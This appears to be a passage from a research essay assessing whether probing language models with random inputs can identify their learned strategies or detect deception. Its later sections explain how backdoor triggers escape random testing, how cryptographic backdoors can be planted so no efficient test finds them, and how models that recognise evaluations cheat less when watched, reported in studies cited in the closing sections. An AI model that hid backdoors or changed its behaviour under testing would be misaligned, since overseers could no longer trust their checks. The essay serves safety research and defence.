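A model can do well on the training data with the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This shortcut fails on the unusual sentences. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "The pilot thanked the nurse". The best model got about two-thirds of such swaps right, but the average was 19%, while guessing would give 50%. Most models therefore followed the shortcut most of the time, and a few mostly didn't. With passive sentences,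 such as "The nurse was thanked by the pilot", no model got more than 4% right.

The models shared much of a bad rule and differed in how far they applied it, so they didn't divide neatly into those with the right rule and those with the wrong one. JDP's argument about information is simplest if rules are separate alternatives, which a series of yes-or-no splits can tell apart. Rules that differ by degree would be harder to sort.

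On some tasks, networks from different training runs learn the same kind of solution. Qian and Pehlevan trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step while updating an internal state, on three tasks. One task was to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected, and the other two tested memory. For each task they trained 40 networks with different seeds and different scales of starting weights. The networks consistently learned to store information in stable or nearly stable states. A developer who restarted training with a new seed, as JDP suggests, would probably have got the same strategy again on these tasks.

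### Basins and generalisation strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the BERT models' rules in their weights. For two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they measured the error $\mathcal{L}$ of the blended models $\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2$ on ordinary sentences. The barrier height between the two models is

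$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \big(\alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big)\Big]$$

Measuring barrier height only over the whole line can miss a barrier. Suppose the error at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The error never exceeds its value at the endpoints, so the barrier height is zero, yet a bump of 0.1 separates the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line, which they call the convexity gap.

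They then sorted the models into two clusters using only these gaps. The clusters matched the models' behaviour on the unusual sentences well, and much better than the sharpness of each model's minimum did. Models in the smaller cluster relied on word overlap. Those in the larger one paid more attention to grammar, but tended to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. With this shortcut, a model wrongly concludes from "If the pilot slept, the nurse left" that the pilot slept. Neither basin contained the correct rule, so a developer would get a model that makes mistakes from either one.

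Juneja and colleagues found a similar split in models trained to recognise duplicate questions, where one cluster did worse on pairs with rearranged words. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, models outside the main basin were extremely rare.

Their results support several of JDP's other premises. A matching algorithm run to undo any reordering of the units found nothing to reorder, so the barriers are probably real. As training continued, models near the centre of a cluster moved further into it, while some word-overlap models near the boundary drifted towards the other cluster. An early check could therefore work for many runs, but not for those near a boundary.

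The main limitation is that blending weights requires two models with the same design, so this method can't show whether a strategy found in small models reappears in large ones. All the models also came from one pretrained BERT. Juneja and colleagues contrast their findings with work on image classifiers, where separate runs seem to end in a single basin once researchers match up the networks' units. The two clusters differed in accuracy on ordinary sentences, so the basins may partly reflect that difference.

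*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* traced the difference between the two groups to the late layers of the network. It compared the ten BERT models that did best on the word-overlap tests with the ten that did worst, using stitching, which passes an input through the early layers of one model and the remaining layers of another. Switching models in the first three-quarters of the network had almost no effect on accuracy. Switching later had little effect when both models came from the same group, but noticeably reduced accuracy when they came from different groups. CKA also distinguished the groups in these late layers.

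Both methods needed only ordinary sentences, so it may be possible to detect a strategy without knowing when it will fail. However, the researchers had already divided the models by their test scores and didn't try to sort unlabelled ones.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Networks can also follow different procedures and still give the same answer as each other to every question. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. There are only 3,481 possible questions, so a researcher can check all of them.

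Many of the networks placed each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to continue from there. In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The logit for each possible answer $c$ is then

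$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

In the pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint lies along half the required angle, or directly opposite, so the network still has to double the angle. It can do this without multiplying its inputs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and layers of ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The logit is approximately

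$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor doesn't depend on $c$, so it leaves the order of the answers unchanged unless it is zero. On an ordinary clock with 12 numbers, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a logit of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other. 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and the pizza algorithm gives every answer a logit of zero.

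Networks reduce this weakness by using several circles with different values of $k$, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by trying every input, and sets out to explain how the layer performs it.

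Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures to separate the algorithms. Distance irrelevance takes the logits of the right answers and asks how much they vary among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, compared with all pairs:

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the standard deviation when } a-b=d}{\text{standard deviation over all pairs}}$$

$q$ is 0 if the logit depends only on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts. Gradient symmetricity measures whether the same small change to either number's embedding has the same effect on the logits. The effects are the same in a pizza network, which uses only the average of the two embeddings. In a clock network, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other.

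| Measure | Access needed | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Answers | 100% | 100% |
| Distance irrelevance | Logits | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | Weights | 99.4% | 33.4% |

An investigator who saw only the answers could not tell these networks apart, even after asking every possible question. With the logits, ordinary questions would be enough, but the investigator would need to know which pattern to look for. Zhong and colleagues found the pattern by plotting the logits of the right answers against the sum and the difference of the two numbers.

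The experiments also bear on JDP's hope that fingerprints from small models will remain valid for large ones. In this one toy task, the strategies that researchers understood became less common as the networks got deeper. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks' arrangements mostly unexplained.

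### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

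The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split up this way. Instead, each group of neurons with the same $k$ responds to a set of numbers close together on its circle. Each set contains the right answer and many wrong ones, and adding the groups' outputs gives the right answer the highest logit. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 59, five randomly chosen circles are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer always leads by more than a tenth of its own logit. They compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that do the same search but store their data differently.

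Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock algorithm doesn't arise naturally. They found that the first layer of neurons in Zhong and colleagues' published clock network contained the midpoints of the pizza algorithm. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The maximum mean discrepancy between the supposed pizza and clock designs was only 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.17 to 0.21 between either of them and a design that receives the two embeddings side by side.

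When they recomputed Zhong and colleagues' two measures, the scores of the supposed clock and pizza designs overlapped, so neither measure always distinguished them. Gradient symmetricity still differed considerably on average, with a discrepancy of 0.77. The designs produce measurably different networks, and the dispute is largely about whether they differ enough to count as different algorithms.

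There may be no general answer, because whether two algorithms count as the same depends on how much detail the description includes. For safety, a difference between two models matters only if they would act differently in some situation that people care about. The BERT models would, since they draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence. The clock and pizza networks give the same answer to every question, so a signature could separate them perfectly and still be useless for JDP's purpose.

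The alternative solutions Qian and Pehlevan obtained by penalising similarity to a standard network are an intermediate case. The penalised networks solved the tasks with oscillations instead of stable states. To see whether this changed their behaviour, the researchers tested them with more noise, longer trials or longer memory periods than usual. The standard networks usually did better under training conditions. On a task that involved remembering an angle, one alternative did much better than the standard network when both the noise and the memory demands were high, and much worse when the memory demands were low.

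A change of mechanism can therefore show up outside the training conditions. But these tests used harder versions of the original tasks, which had right answers, rather than meaningless inputs. The comparison also seems to rest on one network for each alternative, so the results may partly reflect the individual networks. A second alternative did no better than the standard networks at any memory load, and Qian and Pehlevan suggest that it had simply learned the task less well.

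### Different responses without a known difference in rule

A fingerprint may separate two models for reasons that have little to do with the algorithms they learned. Suzuki and colleagues trained language models, three at a time, on the same 100 billion tokens and had them continue the openings of web pages. They trained classifiers to identify which of the three models had written a text. One classifier used only token frequencies, and the other used the whole text. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

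| What differed between the three models | Accuracy from token frequencies | Accuracy from the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |
| Starting weights and data order | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Number of weights (0.5, 1 or 3 billion) | 39.0% | 55.6% |

These accuracies are for single texts, but an investigator can collect many. If the 46.1% classifier's errors fall evenly on the two wrong models, a vote over 100 independent texts would pick the right model about 98% of the time. A difference in random seed alone can therefore produce a reliable fingerprint.

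When only the seed differed, token frequencies alone were almost as informative as the whole text. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that such differences are mostly in word choice and unlikely to cause practical problems. The models also got similar scores on common-sense reasoning tests. This doesn't prove they learned the same rules, because McCoy and colleagues' models also performed similarly on ordinary tests. Suzuki and colleagues didn't look for differences in strategy.

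How the differences between models change during training is more informative. When Suzuki and colleagues continued training to a trillion tokens, the models became harder to tell apart. But the BERT models near the centre of a basin became more firmly settled in it as they trained. Checking whether a difference fades with training might help separate quirks of the seed from differences in strategy, though these two experiments are too different to establish this. SeedPrints also shows that a faint trace of the starting weights survives long training, which limits such a check.

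Comparing internal activations also doesn't settle whether two networks learned the same algorithm. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed two-layer linear networks and found that two networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different representations.

A network with a single hidden unit shows how. Let the first weight be $g$ and the second $1/g$, so that the hidden activation is $gx$ and the output is

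$$y = \frac{1}{g}\,(g\,x) = x$$

Changing $g$ does not change the network's output for any input, including noise. In a layer with many units, each unit can have its own $g$, so two networks that behave identically can represent the same inputs quite differently in their hidden layers. Conversely, two networks with identical hidden layers can compute different functions if their output weights differ.

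Braun and colleagues found that this freedom shrinks when a network has to tolerate noise in its weights. If random errors with variance $\sigma^2$ disturb both weights in the example, the variance of the output is about

$$\sigma^2x^2\Big(g^2 + \frac{1}{g^2}\Big)$$

This is $2\sigma^2x^2$ when $g$ is 1 and about $100\sigma^2x^2$ when $g$ is 10, so a robust network has to keep $g$ close to 1. Two robust networks that do the same task should therefore have more similar representations. That similarity would partly reflect the need for robustness, not only the function they share.

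### What would count as success

For JDP's purpose, a signature would have to track a known strategy across seeds and model sizes, and not change with temperature, word choice or traces of the starting weights. Researchers would need to define the signature before testing it on models they had not used to develop it. It would also have to work on responses to meaningless inputs, because researchers can detect a strategy from its failures only if they already know where it fails.

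None of these studies meets this standard.

| Study | What it separates | Inputs | Holds across seeds | Holds across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juneja and colleagues | Shortcuts in language tasks | Ordinary text | Yes | Can't compare different sizes |
| *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* | The same shortcuts | Ordinary text | Yes | Not tested |
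| Zhong and colleagues | Clock and pizza networks | Every possible sum | Often, but later work found overlap | Partly, in networks of different widths |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Individual training runs | Openings of web pages | No, it detects the seed | No, it detects the size |

The two studies of BERT come closest to showing whether different responses mean different learned algorithms, because they distinguish strategies that lead to different behaviour. But their methods need access to the models' internals, and neither study used meaningless inputs.

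A direct test would take fairly little compute, since McCoy and colleagues have published the weights of all 100 models. A researcher could give every model the same random tokens, use half the models to find a pattern in the logits that correlates with the word-overlap shortcut, and check whether it predicts the behaviour of the other half. Each model's classifier started from different random weights, so the pattern would have to be detectable despite differences unrelated to the shortcut. If the pattern did predict behaviour, the next step would be to test it on BERT models of other sizes, pretrained from other seeds.

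## What sampling random inputs cannot reveal

A signature for the word-overlap shortcut would be fairly easy to look for, because the shortcut affects a model's answers to many sentences. But a dangerous rule might affect only a few inputs, and random sampling is a poor way to find them.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an investigator sends a model $n$ independent random inputs and sees no bad behaviour. If the behaviour occurs on a fraction $p$ of such inputs, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives the result a 5% chance satisfies

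$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 clean responses to random inputs, the investigator can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than 3 in 10,000 inputs from the same distribution. This bound does not apply to other kinds of input. A model that never misbehaves on random tokens could still misbehave on half of all requests about chemistry.

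Suppose the model has a backdoor whose trigger is a fixed run of three tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^3 = 1.25\times10^{14}$ such runs. A random sequence of 1,000 tokens contains 998 three-token runs, so the investigator would need about 125 billion sequences to expect one hit. That many sequences would give only a 63% chance of at least one hit, and raising the chance to 95% would take three times as many.

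The number depends heavily on the form of the trigger and on what the investigator can guess about it.

| Trigger | Random 1,000-token sequences per expected hit |
|---|---|
| One particular token | 50 |
| Two tokens in a row | 2.5 million |
| Three tokens in a row | 125 billion |
| Four tokens in a row | 6 quadrillion |
| Three tokens in a fixed order, with any gaps between them | 750,000 |
| Three tokens in a row, all from a known list of 1,000 | 1 million |

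The last row corresponds to a search limited to under-trained tokens, since Cai and colleagues' method selects 2% of the vocabulary. Finding an input that triggers a backdoor also helps only if the investigator recognises the effect. If the backdoor makes a model write insecure code, a reply to gibberish may look no different.

An investigator can sometimes notice a backdoor without hitting the exact trigger, because training often makes the backdoor respond to other inputs too. Two of the four models that Cai and colleagues marked sometimes gave the secret reply to random strings, although the triggers were at least 11 tokens long and would practically never occur by chance. Noise titration also relies on such side effects. But the other two marked models never gave the secret reply to random strings, and an attacker can make a trigger stricter by training on near misses. An attacker can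 also write an exact check for the trigger into the network by hand. This leaves all other responses unchanged, so they contain no evidence of the backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Choosing inputs cleverly can reveal more than random sampling, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient search can find certain backdoors. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

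One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company builds a signature checker into the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise, it leaves the decision unchanged.

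To find any application on which this classifier differs from the original, an investigator would have to forge a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Reading the weights doesn't help an investigator find such an application, though it might reveal the signature checker, which the construction doesn't hide.

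Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and stay fixed, while training sets the $w_i$. The company draws the $g_i$ from a distribution with a hidden pattern, so that adding the secret key to any input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta+\pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, and so does the decision.

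The company can use the bank's own data and training algorithm, and needs to tamper only with the random number generator. To distinguish the resulting weights from properly random ones, an investigator would have to solve lattice problems that underlie much quantum-resistant cryptography. But the key is easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can find the key by subtracting one from the other.

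Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They describe this kind of backdoor as a proof of concept, because developers usually go on to train all of a network's weights. But they also show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, so further training does not reliably remove a backdoor.

Adding noise to inputs can help neutralise a backdoor that testing on random inputs can't detect. If the bank averages the classifier's answers over many slightly randomised copies of an application, alterations much smaller than the noise lose their effect. This works only under certain smoothness conditions, and a company that knows how much noise the bank adds can make larger alterations.

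The theorems show that passing a test of responses can't guarantee that a model from an untrusted source is safe. They don't show that a deceptive model of the kind JDP feared would be undetectable, because someone has to design all these backdoors, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a signature checker by accident.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a defender can recognise a trigger at the moment someone uses it, and defines the problem as a game.

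1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$, but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

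The trigger must be chosen at random. An attacker who knew it from the start could begin with a function that already had a backdoor for that trigger and then remove the backdoor, and the defender could not then tell the original from the altered version.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, but not otherwise.

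The winning strategy relies on random samples rarely hitting the trigger. The defender collects the suspect function's answers to about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and uses them to predict its answer to the input being checked. At least four times out of five, the sample contains no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's actual answer. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and a prediction from a clean sample is wrong at most 0.05% of the time.

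This defence resembles distillation in which a student learns the teacher's usual behaviour but not its rare exception. The general version takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. But if one-way functions exist and programs can be obfuscated (rewritten so that nobody can tell apart two versions with the same behaviour), no fast defence works for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. Large neural networks may be flexible enough to have the same problem.

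Inspecting the function's structure can be much faster than sampling. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives an answer at an endpoint called a leaf. If the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, a leaf 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than 0.1% of random inputs to leaves at least that deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve such a leaf, so the defender can reject any input that reaches one. The defender needs no samples to do this, but researchers don't have an equivalent of leaf depth for large neural networks.

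### Estimating what is too rare to sample

Developers also want to know before release how often a model will misbehave. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate probabilities far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. They were motivated partly by deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model might misbehave only in rare circumstances.

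Researchers gave small transformers sequences of random tokens from eight distributions and asked how often the model would rank a particular token as most likely to come next. To get reference values, they ran about 4.3 billion sequences from each distribution. The probabilities they tested ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. A one-in-a-billion output appears only about four times in 4.3 billion sequences, so the reference values for the rarest outputs could easily be off by half.

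One approach they tested is importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from the original distribution $p$, the program draws them from a distribution $q$ that makes the target output more common, then corrects for the change:

$$P(\text{target}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}[\text{target}]\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

If an input is 1,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, a hit on it counts for only a thousandth.

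The other approach extrapolates from ordinary activations. Suppose the gap between the leading logit and the target's is normally distributed, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten thousand samples would almost certainly include no case in which the target's logit is the highest, but their mean and standard deviation would imply that the probability of this is about one in a billion. Wu and Hilton's best-known version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into a part that favours the target and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 10,000 samples give 100 million combinations.

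Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that this comparison first adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities, which a real investigator wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest targets, so its estimate was zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

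Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest. It repeats this with a stricter cut-off each round. If a tenth of the population is kept in each of nine rounds, the estimate is $0.1^9$, one in a billion. The method was less biased than QLD, and more accurate on two of three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit.

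None of these methods solves the problem of an exact trigger. A search works only if near misses raise the target's logit, and extrapolation works only if ordinary activations vary in the direction of the target. Both conditions may fail in a network that checks for three exact tokens. Wu and Hilton note a similar difficulty with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function for which nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output.

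Later work covers other kinds of rare event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model's own random choices will lead to a rare outcome. Its method alters the model's weights to make the outcome more common, then corrects for the change as in importance sampling. In the settings that were easiest to check, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only black-box access and works through successively more severe cases. The method's average estimates agreed with direct sampling in all four settings where the paper compared them, all involving excessively long or repetitive replies.

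The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes eventually to avoid sampling altogether. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. For example, a formula gives the average output of a ReLU unit whose input is normally distributed, so there is no need to run any inputs. For some computing budgets, the method's squared error was over 100 times smaller than that of sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer.

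However, those networks were untrained, with random weights. The Alignment Research Center says that even matching random sampling on a 432-weight model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained models, would be a major breakthrough.

### A model that recognises the probe

Sampling can miss even a common behaviour if the model recognises the test and hides that behaviour. JDP's main reply to this worry was to check models early, before they were capable of hiding anything. He gave this reply in *anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of instruct*, the 2023 post that contained his proposal.

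He also argued that training would eliminate models that withheld their best guess on strange inputs. New material in the training data looks at first like plausible nonsense, so a model that treated it as a test would learn less than its competitors. A more sophisticated model would have to imitate the answers of a different version of itself, down to subtle statistical patterns. It would have no chance to adapt to the probe, because developers would shut down a flagged model at once.

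The argument about withheld guesses is stronger for text that resembles new training data than for pure noise. Training penalises a bad guess only on inputs that occur in training, and random tokens hardly ever do. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to give completely uninformative answers to noise, with almost no loss of accuracy. A model could therefore learn to treat noise as a special case without being aware that it is being tested. It might not even need to change its responses to hide a goal, because a goal that affects its behaviour only when it could gain something may never affect how it responds to gibberish.

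A commenter on the post noted that restarting training whenever a model fails the check also selects for deceptive models that pass it. Suppose 90% of training runs produce a deceptive model, and the check catches 95% of these without flagging any honest ones. Of the models that pass, 31% will still be deceptive. If 99% of runs produce a deceptive model, the figure rises to 83%. Another commenter doubted that all deceptive models would share a signature. If they don't, the deceptive models that pass would tend to be kinds that were not used to develop the check.

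Current models often suspect that they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that researchers have seen this in a range of models and tests, and that models occasionally change their behaviour in response. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports more generally that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

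A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen studied OpenAI's safety tests for agents and found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and correct and false descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. After peralice added a line saying that a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of attempts in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The line hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it affected the newer model.

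These experiments used agent tasks, so they don't measure how often models suspect a test when they receive meaningless inputs. A string of random tokens is obviously unusual, but it gives no clue to what the investigator is looking for. If Hsu and Arnesen's result carries over to such inputs, a model that suspected a test might still not know which answer to give.

The method of measurement probably matters too. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can use that reasoning to assess whether it is being tested. SeedPrints measures the logits after a single pass through the network, which gives the model far less opportunity to do this.

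The evidence also comes from finished models, while JDP wanted to check models early in training, so it doesn't refute his main reply. But it makes the timing of the check more important, because developers would need to know when a model can first recognise a probe and whether its generalisation strategy has settled by then. Some of Juneja and colleagues' BERT models were slow to settle, so checking a model before it can evade the probe may sometimes give inaccurate results.
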